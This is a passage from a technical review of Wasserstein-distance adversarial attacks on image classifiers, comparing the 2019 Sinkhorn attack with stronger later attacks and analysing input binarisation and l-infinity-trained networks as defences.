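| With the pixel-range constraint | 0.460 | 78 minutes |
| The same, reusing multipliers from the previous step | 0.460 | 38 minutes |
| The same, with new steps | 0.135 | 38 minutes |

A small rise from 0.443 to 0.460 is expected when an attacker loses some options. The new steps produced all the improvement, cutting the average radius by more than two thirds without taking longer.

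One change was to make the steps much larger. Hu and colleagues let a step change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. For a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, that is the brightness of six white pixels, or sixty times the 2019 step of 0.1. At radii below 0.12, they set the step size to half the radius, because larger steps slowed the projection without strengthening the attack. Steps above 8% caused numerical problems.

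Step size matters because of the inward pull. The smoothing distorts the projection most when w is close to the original image and the squared-distance term is tiny. Moving one pixel by 0.06 adds ½ × 0.06² = 0.0018 to that term, slightly more than the 0.0016 that blurring could gain in the calculation above. A large step can therefore still affect the projected image, although the projection remains inaccurate.

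Hu and colleagues also changed the direction of each step. The 2019 attack used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moved by the same amount. Hu and colleagues instead used ℓ2 steps, which move each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and scaled them so that the largest change to any pixel was the same as in a sign step. They chose ℓ2 steps because sign steps are known to give weaker attacks under ordinary vector norms.

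ℓ2 steps probably have a further advantage over sign steps in the Wasserstein case, because brightness can move between pixels but the total is fixed. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.9 and 0.1. Moving a unit of brightness from the second to the first raises the loss by about 0.8. A sign step raises both pixels equally, so it favours neither once the projection restores the total brightness. An ℓ2 step raises the first pixel nine times as much as the second, so brightness moves towards the first. In separate tests on a defended network, larger steps and ℓ2 steps each made the attack stronger.

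### Working on the transport plan

Checking an image against the budget takes a linear programme, but to check a transport plan you only have to multiply each amount by its distance and add up. Wu and colleagues took advantage of this by searching over plans:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ L(z,y),\quad z_j=\sum_i\Pi_{ij},\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta.$$

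L is the loss and y is the true label, as before. The image is no longer normalised here, so the budget δ is ε times its total brightness. The upper limit on pixel values is missing because the repair step at the end enforces it. The gradient with respect to the plan is easy to compute, since brightness arriving at pixel j has the same effect on the loss wherever it came from. Every entry in column j of the plan therefore has the same gradient, which is the ordinary image gradient at pixel j.

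Their version of PGD takes a gradient step on the plan. The resulting table G usually breaks the constraints, so the attack then finds the allowed plan nearest to G. They first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between correcting the row totals and correcting the cost, but it was too slow. Wu reports that on a plan of only 100 × 100 entries, it took a few hundred rounds to begin converging at a steady rate.

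The method they settled on again uses a price of distance, ψ (λ in their notation). For any given price, the best plan is

$$\Pi(\psi)=\arg\min_{\Pi\ge0,\ \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i}\ \sum_{i,j}\big(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij}+\psi C_{ij}\big)^2.$$

This splits into a separate small problem for each row, which a known algorithm solves exactly by sorting the row's entries. The transport cost of the resulting plan falls as the penalty weight rises, so bisection can find the right weight. Each step tries the midpoint of the current range, then raises the lower end to that midpoint if the plan is over budget and reduces the upper end to it otherwise.

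An example with two pixels, adapted from one in the paper, makes this concrete. All the mass, 1 unit, is at pixel 1. The distance between the pixels is 1 and the budget is 0.5, so at most half of the mass may move. The loss falls by 1 for each unit that stays and rises by 1 for each unit that moves. Starting from a plan that moves nothing, a gradient step of size 0.8 gives the row (0.2, 0.8), which moves 0.8 units and is over budget. At price ψ, the nearest plan moves 0.8 − ψ/2. A bound in the paper shows that the right price cannot exceed 2.6, and bisection proceeds as follows:

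| Price tried | Mass moved | Within the budget of 0.5? | Remaining range for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | 0.150 | yes | 0 to 1.300 |
| 0.650 | 0.475 | yes | 0 to 0.650 |
| 0.325 | 0.638 | no | 0.325 to 0.650 |
| 0.488 | 0.556 | no | 0.488 to 0.650 |

The range narrows towards 0.6, where exactly half the mass moves. Wu and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the final range so that the plan never exceeds the budget. In their experiments, 15 rounds were usually enough.

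"Exact" here means that the algorithm finds the nearest plan, which is a different and easier problem than finding the nearest image. Apart from the pixel limit, the plans within the budget produce exactly the images in the ball, so searching over plans misses none of them. PGD on plans can still stop at a local maximum of the loss, like any other gradient attack on a neural network.

### Frank-Wolfe and the two-pixel failure

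The second attack from Wu and colleagues needs no projection. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that approximates the loss by a linear function at each round. If H is the negative of the loss gradient, the algorithm looks for the allowed plan that is best for this linear function and then moves part of the way towards it:

$$\hat\Pi=\arg\min_{\Pi\ \text{allowed}}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}H_{ij},\qquad \Pi\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\Pi+\eta\,\hat\Pi,\qquad \eta=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

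Here t counts the rounds. The new plan is a mixture of two plans within the budget, so it is within the budget too.

The linear problem also has a version with a single price:

$$\max_{\psi\ge0}\ -\psi\delta+\sum_i x_i\min_j\big(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij}\big).$$

For a given ψ, each pixel sends all its mass to the destination with the lowest H_ij + ψC_ij. The best ψ is easy to find, but recovering the transport plan from it is harder.

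The two-pixel case shows why. Staying has H = 1 and moving has H = −1, so the attacker would like to move everything and can afford to move half. The correct plan leaves 0.5 where it is and moves 0.5. The function to maximise is −0.5ψ + min(1, −1 + ψ), which rises until ψ = 2 and falls afterwards. So the right price is 2. But at this price staying costs 1 and moving costs −1 + 2 = 1, and every way of dividing the mass is equally good. Leaving all of it in place is allowed but useless to the attacker, and moving all of it costs twice the budget. (The paper has these two extremes the wrong way round.)

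Rounding error makes this worse, because the whole unit moves if the computed multiplier is slightly below 2 and nothing moves if it is slightly above. No value of the multiplier gives the half-and-half split, so the attack may return an image outside the ball. The exact projection avoids this problem because its squared terms leave only one best plan for each value of the multiplier.

Wu and colleagues solved the problem by adding the same smoothing term as the 2019 attack, γ ΣΠ log Π, to the linear step. The plan at price ψ is then

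$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}.$$

In the two-pixel case, the share that moves is 1/(1 + e^{(ψ−2)/γ}), which is one half at ψ = 2. With γ = 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in ψ changes the share to 0.475 or 0.525, so a small error now has only a small effect on the transport plan.

Smoothing with a γ of 0.001 fixes this attack but harmed the 2019 one because the quantities it is weighed against differ in size. Wu and colleagues scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which makes differences between destinations large compared with 0.001. A destination that is better than another by only 0.01 receives about 22,000 times as much mass. In the 2019 projection, the smoothing term was often larger than the squared distances between normalised images.

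The new methods are also faster. On MNIST, the 2019 projection took 80 to 92 cycles, while bisection took 15 rounds. Each round of the exact projection ran five to seven times faster than a cycle of the 2019 method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the Frank-Wolfe step was two to three times faster again. On ImageNet, the exact projection's advantage was smaller and depended on the hardware, and the 2019 method was slightly faster per cycle on one of the two graphics cards tested.

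### Results on undefended classifiers

Wu and colleagues ran all these methods except Hu and colleagues' against the same undefended networks. They ran the 2019 attack at two levels of smoothing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the heavier level is the one Wong and colleagues had chosen. The lighter level is the lowest at which the attack did not break down completely.

| Dataset (accuracy without attack) | Radius | 2019 attack, heavier smoothing | 2019 attack, lighter smoothing | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
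|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (98.9%) | 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| | 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| | 0.5 | 40.1% | failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (94.8%) | 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| | 0.003 | 89.5% | 78.3% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| | 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 100 images (72.0%) | 0.001 | 68.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| | 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

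The exact attack is much stronger than the 2019 attack even at the smallest radii. At radius 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the 2019 attack with its original smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points, while the exact attack lowered it by 64. The 2019 paper needed a radius of 0.1 to bring the same network down to 3%, and the exact attack brought it down to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. Tuning γ closes part of the gap, but numerical failures prevent it from going much further.

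Frank-Wolfe is slightly weaker than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about level with it on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues suggest that it is weaker because its linear step is approximate and because they did not tune its step-size schedule. An attacker who wants a quick result without tuning would lose little attack strength by using it.

The ImageNet figures deserve less weight because they come from only the first 100 photographs in the validation set, so each photograph changes the accuracy by a full percentage point. The network classified 72 of them correctly before any attack. With 100 photographs, every accuracy should be a whole-number percentage, as it is for the new attacks. The 2019 attack's fractional results, such as 38.1%, suggest that some photographs were left out, perhaps because of numerical failures. The difference between 38.1% and 7% is too large for this to explain, but I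 would not quote the 38.1% to the decimal.

No table compares the attacks of Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues on an undefended network, but the published numbers allow a rough comparison on MNIST. The average radius needed to fool a network equals the area under its curve of accuracy against radius. Joining the exact attack's accuracies at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with straight lines gives an area of about 0.13, close to the 0.135 that Hu and colleagues report. The same calculation for the 2019 attack gives 0.39 up to radius 0.5, with a little more beyond it, which is reasonably close to Hu and colleagues' 0.443.

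Large ℓ2 steps with a smoothed projection seem to work about as well as an exact search over plans, at least here. The comparison is loose because the two teams handled the pixel limit differently and may not have used identical networks. Still, it is reassuring that two separate studies reached similar estimates of how much the 2019 attack missed.

### Do the changes follow the shapes in the image?

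Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations looked like the images they came from. On an MNIST digit, the perturbation followed the strokes, while an ℓ∞ attack also changed the empty background. They saw the same on CIFAR-10 and treated it as a feature of the Wasserstein distance that made these attacks more natural than ordinary noise.

Wu and colleagues think the smoothing was responsible. Their exact attack and Frank-Wolfe at γ = 0.001 both move only a few pixels. As they raised γ in the Frank-Wolfe attack, the outlines of objects gradually appeared in the perturbations.

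Heavy smoothing produces outlines, as a row of six pixels shows. Suppose the row is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and every pixel sends a tenth of its mass to each neighbour. Inside the white area, each pixel receives as much as it loses, so nothing changes. At the edge, the third pixel sends 0.1 to the fourth and gets nothing back, so the row becomes (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The perturbation changes only the two pixels beside the edge, so it traces the edge without using the classifier.

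Without smoothing, nothing in the attack favours spreading mass around. The version of the linear step with a single multiplier on transport cost moves a pixel's mass only if some destination raises the loss by more than the multiplier times the transport cost. The attack therefore uses its budget on the moves that raise the loss most per unit of transport cost, and a small budget allows only a few of them.

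The Frank-Wolfe comparison is good evidence because Wu and colleagues changed only γ. Their pictures of the 2019 attack are less conclusive because, to make the effect visible, they ran it for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. At the usual step size, the perturbations were blurry and did not always follow shapes clearly, though they were still far denser than those of the exact attack. Neither side counted how many pixels each attack changes, so the argument relies on example images.

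Wong and colleagues are right that the perturbation resembles the image on MNIST. With 5 × 5 squares, mass can travel at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically, and black pixels have no mass to move. Background further from the strokes than that therefore cannot change, however little smoothing the attacker uses. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, almost every pixel has some brightness to move, and the resemblance seems to be mostly blur.

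## Input binarisation as a defence

Input binarisation turns every pixel fully black or fully white before the classifier receives the image:

$$b(x_j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_j\ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } x_j<0.5\end{cases}$$

Binarisation sets every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network, so a change to the image can affect the output only if it moves a pixel across 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of ε can do this only to pixels that start within ε of the threshold. At ε = 0.1, these are the pixels between 0.4 and 0.6.

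Few MNIST pixels have values between 0.4 and 0.6. The dataset's mean pixel value (0.1307) and standard deviation (0.3081) give an upper bound. For a pixel with value x, the product x(1 − x) is zero if the pixel is black or white and at least 0.24 if x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The average of this product over the dataset is 0.1307 − (0.3081² + 0.1307²), or about 0.0187, so at most 0.0187 / 0.24 = 7.8% of pixels can lie in that range. That is about 61 of the 784 pixels in an average image. The real number must be lower, because the bound assumes that every other pixel is exactly black or white.

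Most of these grey pixels lie along the edges of strokes, so flipping them makes a stroke slightly thicker or thinner. Without the threshold, the same attacker could change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each.

This makes binarisation a surprisingly good ℓ∞ defence on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not do much better than simple binarisation. The two perform similarly because the network's first layer had learned to threshold the image, as Mądry and colleagues found when they inspected it.

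### Earlier defences that rounded pixel values

Binarisation is the simplest of several defences that reduce the number of values a pixel can take. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed *Feature Squeezing*, which rounds pixel values or smooths the image, and flags the input as suspicious if this changes the classifier's output by a large amount. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, evaded it with an attack that took the squeezing into account.

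Thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of binary values, one for each brightness level. Under an attack described in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied the family of defences that round pixel values in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They found that rounding works on MNIST, where pixel values form tight clusters, but is much less effective on datasets without such clusters, such as CIFAR-10.

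Rounding only protects an image that has few pixels near a threshold, which explains the difference. Suppose that brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that an ℓ∞ attacker can raise each pixel by up to 0.03. Without rounding, the average rise is 0.03. With a single threshold, the 3% of pixels just below it can cross, and each jumps by 1.0, so the average rise is still 0.03. With eight levels there are seven thresholds, so 21% of pixels can cross one, and each jumps by 1/7, which again gives an average of 0.03.

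MNIST digits meet that condition, but a Wasserstein attacker does not need it to fail.

### Half a move counts as a whole one

A Wasserstein budget does not limit the change to each pixel separately. If a white pixel is beside a black one, (1, 0), moving 0.51 units of brightness across gives (0.49, 0.51), which the threshold turns into (0, 1). The network therefore receives a full one-pixel move, although the attacker moved only about half the brightness. The attacker's change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.51, far above the usual MNIST limits of 0.1 to 0.3.

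The mean pixel value is 0.1307, so an average digit has about 102 units of brightness. One such flip therefore requires about 0.5 / 102 = 0.005 of radius.

| Radius | Brightness × distance available | Flips between neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 51 | about 100 |
| 1.0 | 102 | about 200 |

An average digit has the total brightness of only about 102 white pixels, so a radius of 0.5 is enough to move nearly all of its white pixels by one place in the binarised image that the network receives.

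The doubling holds for longer moves as well. Let x be a black-and-white image and x′ another with the same number of white pixels. Mix them as

$$z=(1-t)\,x+t\,x',\qquad t \text{ slightly above } \tfrac12.$$

Every pixel that is white in x′ is now above 0.5 and every other pixel is below it, so the network receives x′ after binarisation. The perturbation has size W(x, z) = t·W(x, x′), just over half the distance from x to x′. An attacker with radius ε can therefore make the network receive almost any black-and-white image within 2ε of x that has the right number of white pixels.

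The attacker can also make white pixels disappear. Here is a cross-section of a stroke two pixels wide, before and after:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| What the network sees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total brightness is still 2.0, and the brightness moved times the distance it moved comes to 1.06. A person would see a wider, greyer stroke in the altered image, but binarisation would erase that stroke before the image reached the network.

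Suppose that the top of a 9 is a bar five pixels long and two thick. Greying the bar enough for the threshold to erase it takes 5 × 1.06 = 5.3 units of transport, a radius of about 0.05, and what remains looks much like a 4. Binarisation makes this attack possible, because a network without the threshold still receives the grey bar and may well classify the digit correctly.

Treating every stroke this way would erase the whole digit. The radius needed would be about 0.53 if all strokes were two pixels wide and about 0.86 if they were three pixels wide. Very thick digits and digits with small loops would need a larger radius because they have less black space nearby to absorb the brightness. The network must give every blank image the same label, so its accuracy on erased digits can't exceed the share of the most common digit in the test set, about 11%.

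At a radius of around 1, an altered digit may no longer show what the original did, but this objection has less force here because a digit drawn in grey is still easy to read. Real strokes have grey edges, which change the Wasserstein distances somewhat. No published experiment seems to have tried the erasing attack, though it needs no gradient and would be easy to run.

### What the threshold does take away

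Binarisation doubles a large move but erases a small one. If an attacker moves 0.4 units from a white pixel to a black neighbour, the network's binarised input does not change.

At radius 0.1 the attacker has a budget of about ten units. Twenty moves of 0.51 produce twenty flips, while thirty moves of 0.34 use the same amount of the budget and produce none. Against a plain network, both sets of moves would have some effect, and an attacker could combine many slight changes to find whatever the network is most sensitive to. Binarisation removes that option, at least for pixels that start out black or white.

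How much binarisation helps depends on whether the best attack on the plain network uses small moves. If the network's score were linear in pixel brightness, binarisation would not help. Each unit of brightness moved from one pixel to another would raise the loss by a fixed amount, so the attacker would choose the most effective moves and make them in full. With the threshold in place, those same moves would use half as much of the attacker's budget.

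Real networks are not linear, and one trained only on black-and-white digits may respond to flips differently from one trained on greyscale digits. The arithmetic does not establish how many flips it takes to fool such a network. It does show that the attacker has enough of them at radii where digits are still legible, and that any protection must come from how the attacker uses the budget.

The 2019 attack used its perturbation budget inefficiently, because the threshold erases many of the small changes that the attack's smoothing produces. A test with that attack should therefore make binarisation look more robust than it is.

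### The 2019 result

Wong and colleagues tested a binarised MNIST network with this attack. On unaltered digits it was 98.73% accurate, so on MNIST the threshold costs almost nothing. For radius 1, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*, the page that accompanies their code, give these figures:

| MNIST network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at radius 1 |
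|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 4% |
| Binarised inputs | 99% | 14% |

(The text of their paper has the attack fooling the undefended network on 94% of images, which would leave 6% and not 4%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Binarisation was the weakest of the three MNIST defences in this comparison. With it, about one digit in ten was still classified correctly under attack, even though the attack was badly suited to binarisation. Since adversarial accuracy can only overstate robustness, this result is enough to show that Wasserstein attacks defeat binarisation at radius 1. As far as anyone has checked, the altered images stayed within that radius, because this attack rarely came near the edge of the Wasserstein ball.

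The result at radius 1 is less informative about smaller radii, which matter most, because two networks can both have close to zero accuracy at radius 1 and very different accuracies at 0.3.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, compared the binarised network with their own defence, which averages a classifier's votes over many randomly altered copies of the image. Under the 2019 attack, their defence was more accurate at every attack radius they plotted. They counted it as wrong whenever it declined to give a label, so the comparison did not favour it in that respect.

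This ranks binarisation below one more defence, but only under the 2019 attack. The two defences hide their gradients in different ways, so a stronger attack might weaken one far more than the other, which could change the ranking.

### Getting a gradient through the threshold

A gradient attack on a binarised network has an obvious problem. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is

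$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}\cdot\frac{d b_j}{d x_j},$$

and the last factor is zero everywhere except at exactly 0.5, where it does not exist. An attack that follows this formula literally receives a gradient of zero for every pixel.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes the standard way around this, backward-pass approximation. The attacker runs the image through the real threshold to get the network's output, but when working back from the loss to the pixels, replaces the threshold with a smooth function that resembles it. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which has a slope of 1:

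$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}\bigg|_{b=b(x)}.$$

The attacker computes how the loss would change if pixel j of the black-and-white image became slightly greyer, and uses this gradient to alter the original image before binarisation. The gradient is wrong in detail, but it only needs to give a direction that tends to help the attack. The attacker then applies the real threshold to the altered image to test whether the attack has succeeded.

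People who train networks with rounded values use the same trick, which they call the straight-through method. In *ProxQuant*, Bai, Wang and Liberty (2018) call it a key mechanism in such training and say that little is understood about why it works.

On MNIST, a steep S-shaped curve is a worse replacement for the threshold than the identity, even though it is closer to the real threshold. For example, the curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))) has a slope of 5 at the threshold but only about 0.0009 at a black pixel. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the curve would shrink their gradients to almost nothing, while the identity leaves the gradients of all pixels unchanged.

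Levine and Feizi faced a similar problem with their own defence, which counts votes and so has no gradient to follow either. To attack it, they averaged the underlying classifier's probabilities over 128 noisy copies of the image and followed the gradient of that average. They then tested each altered image against the real defence, using 10,000 copies.

Wong and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they obtained gradients for the binarised network. The result itself is a clue. Suppose that they had used the literal gradient. Their attack steps by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the steps would have done nothing. Only the smoothed projection would have altered the image, and after enough repetitions it would settle on a plain blur:

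$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-\psi C_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{-\psi C_{ik}}}.$$

This is the plan from the 2019 projection with every β set to zero, as happens when the projection returns its input unchanged. At radius 1, with mass moving only within 5 × 5 squares, ψ is about 1.42. A long straight stroke two pixels wide would then have a brightness of about 0.70 inside and 0.25 just outside, and the threshold would restore the original stroke.

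A blur of this kind might damage thin or faint digits, but it could hardly make the network misclassify 86% of the test set. The attack very probably had a usable gradient, either from a replacement for the threshold or from a copy of the network without the threshold. The remaining 14% accuracy is therefore unlikely to reflect complete gradient masking.

Partial masking is still possible. When the identity replaces the threshold in computing gradients, a move of 0.1 in five pixels counts as much as a move of 0.5 in one, although the threshold deletes all five small moves. The 2019 step size makes this worse. Each step changes a pixel by 0.1, so a black pixel needs five steps in the same direction to reach the threshold, while the projection keeps pulling the image back towards the original. Until a pixel crosses the threshold, the network's input and the approximate gradient stay the same.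 The attack took only ten steps at each radius before increasing it.

### Networks with binary weights are a different defence

The term "binarised neural network" usually refers to a network whose weights and signals between layers take only the values +1 and −1, to save memory and computation. The input image can remain greyscale, so the term does not imply input binarisation.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested networks of this type in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*. They left the first layer at full precision, so changing a pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 still changed the network's input. The arithmetic of flips does not apply to these networks, and the attacks used ordinary vector norms, so the results don't show how well an input threshold defends against a Wasserstein attack.

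The study is still useful as a warning about gradients. Galloway and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks in two ways. One attack took a single step along the network's own gradient. The other trained a substitute network to imitate the target, made adversarial examples for the substitute and tried them on the target. These are the accuracies of their largest networks, without adversarial training:

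| Network | Own gradient, ℓ∞ limit 0.1 | Own gradient, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Substitute's gradient, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scaling factor | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The binary network looks by far the most robust when attacked using its own gradient, with 78% accuracy at 0.3. That figure is the product of a misleading gradient, since an attack using a substitute model left only 39%. An attacker with full access could also train a substitute, so the network's true robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 39%.

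Galloway and colleagues traced part of this to the size of the network's outputs. In a binary network with 64 filters in its first layer, the raw class scores were about four times as large as in the full-precision version. Large scores push the final probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes. Adding a small learned scaling factor inside the network removed both this problem and the apparent robustness.

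They suspected a second cause, which is harder to remove. A network with thresholds inside it has a jagged loss, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. In a tiny network they trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, a threshold in a hidden layer was enough to produce sharp peaks in the gradient. A threshold on the input has the same effect on a gradient attack.

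Longer attacks partly made up for this. A stronger, iterative attack reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero accuracy within 100 steps. One binary network that drew some of its weights at random on each run still had 71% accuracy after 100 steps, but only 38% after 1,000. The 2019 Wasserstein test used only ten steps at each radius, so a longer attack might have reduced accuracy much further.

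### The missing test with stronger attacks

The 2020 attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of other networks, so the obvious next step is to run them on the binarised one, but nobody seems to have published the result. Hu and colleagues include the 2019 binarised network in their code release, with an option for attacking it, but give no accuracy for it in the text or tables of their paper. The experiment would take little computing time, since their attack takes about 27 minutes on the full MNIST test set for a network trained against Wasserstein attacks.

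Two attacks give reason to expect a figure well below 14% at radius 1, and a steep fall at smaller radii. Hu and colleagues' steps are large enough to carry a pixel across the threshold in a single update. Wu and colleagues' exact attack moves only a few pixels a long way, which also suits attacking a threshold.

But neither attack was built for one, and an unimpressive result would not prove much. Both would still count small moves as progress. An attack designed for binarisation could search over black-and-white images directly. For any candidate pattern b′, the cheapest image that produces it has the cost

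$$c(b')=\min_z W(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases}0.5\le z_j\le 1 & \text{where } b'_j=1,\\ 0\le z_j\le 0.5-\tau & \text{where } b'_j=0,\end{cases}\quad \sum_j z_j=\sum_j x_j,$$

where τ is a tiny margin that keeps black pixels below the threshold. This is a linear programme, so a standard solver can compute the cost exactly. The attacker then looks for a pattern that the network misclassifies and that costs no more than ε.

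There are far too many patterns to try them all, but a simple search would be a reasonable start. It would rank possible flips by their effect on the loss per unit of Wasserstein distance, using the network's gradient at the current black-and-white image, then make the best flip and repeat. The identity approximation is less of a problem here, because the search only considers complete flips and can check each one by running the network. The search would also test whether erasing a few well-chosen strokes uses as little Wasserstein distance on real digits as it does in theory.

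## Models trained against pixel-by-pixel perturbations

Whereas binarisation changes the image before the network receives it, training against ℓp perturbations changes the network so that it tolerates small changes to every pixel. This tolerance may or may not extend to attacks that move brightness between pixels. Wong and colleagues ran their 2019 attack on two networks from earlier work on provable ℓ∞ robustness. For many images, one can prove that changing each pixel by up to a set limit does not alter such a network's prediction. The limit was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 (about 0.008) for CIFAR-10.

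| Network | Accuracy without attack | Radius of the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 98.9% | 1.0 | 4% |
| MNIST, provably ℓ∞-robust | 98.2% | 1.0 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.7% | 0.1 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, provably ℓ∞-robust | 66.3% | 0.1 | 61% |

(The MNIST accuracies under attack come from the page that accompanies the 2019 code. For the ℓ∞-robust MNIST network, the paper itself gives only a plot.)

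On these figures, much of the robustness carries over to Wasserstein-bounded attacks. Under attack, the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network still correctly classified 92% of the photographs it had originally got right, compared with 3% for the undefended network. The protection was weaker on MNIST, where the network's accuracy also fell to zero as the radius grew beyond 1.

As Wong and colleagues point out, the CIFAR-10 comparison is flawed because the ℓ∞-robust network is smaller than the undefended one, with only 16 to 64 filters in each of its four blocks. The paper does not include an undefended network of the same size, so the effect of the training cannot be separated from the effect of the size. The ℓ∞-robust network is also a poor classifier, getting 34% of unaltered photographs wrong, more than six times the undefended network's error rate. A network that reacts weakly to everything in the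 image will also react weakly to an attack. The MNIST comparison looks more reliable, because the ℓ∞-robust network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The larger doubt is about the strength of the attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the exact attack in Wu's thesis was roughly as effective at radius 0.005 as the 2019 attack was at 0.1. If the same factor of twenty held for the ℓ∞-robust network, its 61% accuracy would correspond to radius 0.005. On MNIST, Hu and colleagues' attack cut the average radius needed by a factor of about 3.3, so the ℓ∞-robust network's 48% accuracy would correspond to a radius of about 0.3. The ℓ∞-robust networks would still be far ahead of undefended networks, whose accuracy at those two radii is only 3.4% and 1.4%.

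That conversion may overstate their robustness, though. Smoothing makes the 2019 attack spread brightness thinly over many pixels. In the CIFAR-10 examples that Wong and colleagues show, the largest change to any pixel was 0.165, summed over the three colour channels. ℓ∞ training teaches a network to tolerate small, widespread changes, although some of these exceeded the limit of 0.008. The exact attack makes large changes to a few pixels, which ℓ∞ training does not include.

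### How far an ℓ∞ guarantee reaches

An ℓ∞ guarantee implies some Wasserstein robustness, but only within a tiny radius. No pixel can gain or lose more brightness than the attacker moves in total, and each unit has to travel at least one pixel. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 units therefore cannot change any pixel by more than 0.1, so an ℓ∞ guarantee with a limit of 0.1 covers every image in that Wasserstein ball. An average MNIST digit has about 102 units of brightness, so the radius is 0.1 / 102, or about 0.001. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 1,450 units and a limit of 2/255, it is about 0.000005.

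Whether the protection reaches further depends on how the network uses its pixels, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose that the classifier computes the score Σ w_j x_j and is right as long as the score is positive. An ℓ∞ attacker with limit κ changes every pixel in the harmful direction. A Wasserstein attacker with a budget of δ units picks the pair of pixels that gives the largest loss of score per unit of distance. The most that each can take off the score is

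$$\ell_\infty:\ \ \kappa\sum_j |w_j|,\qquad\qquad \text{Wasserstein:}\ \ \delta\,\max_{i\neq j}\frac{w_i-w_j}{C_{ij}}.$$

If one pixel carries all the weight, the two attackers are equally strong when δ = κ. If all n weights have the same size and differ only in sign, the Wasserstein attacker needs δ = κn/2 to match the ℓ∞ attacker. With the limits of the two networks above, an ℓ∞ guarantee then extends to these Wasserstein radii:

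| Where the weight lies | MNIST (κ = 0.1) | CIFAR-10 (κ = 2/255) |
|---|---|---|
| All on one pixel | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| Spread evenly over all pixels | 0.38 | 0.008 |

If ℓ∞ training makes a network rely evenly on many pixels, it could protect the network against Wasserstein attacks at radii where undefended networks fail completely. Similar weights on neighbouring pixels would extend this protection to larger radii, because moving brightness between those pixels does little to help the attacker.

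Even the favourable case on CIFAR-10 reaches a radius of only 0.008, a twelfth of the 0.1 radius at which the network kept 61% accuracy. That accuracy is still possible, because real networks are not linear and many images have a larger margin than the proof requires, but a weak attack more likely explains much of it.

### An attack that could only reach the next pixel

Wong and colleagues normally let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around its starting pixel. With 3 × 3 squares, their attack still reduced the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 2.8% at radius 1.83, but it couldn't get the ℓ∞-robust network below 41%. With wider squares, it reduced the robust network's accuracy to zero.

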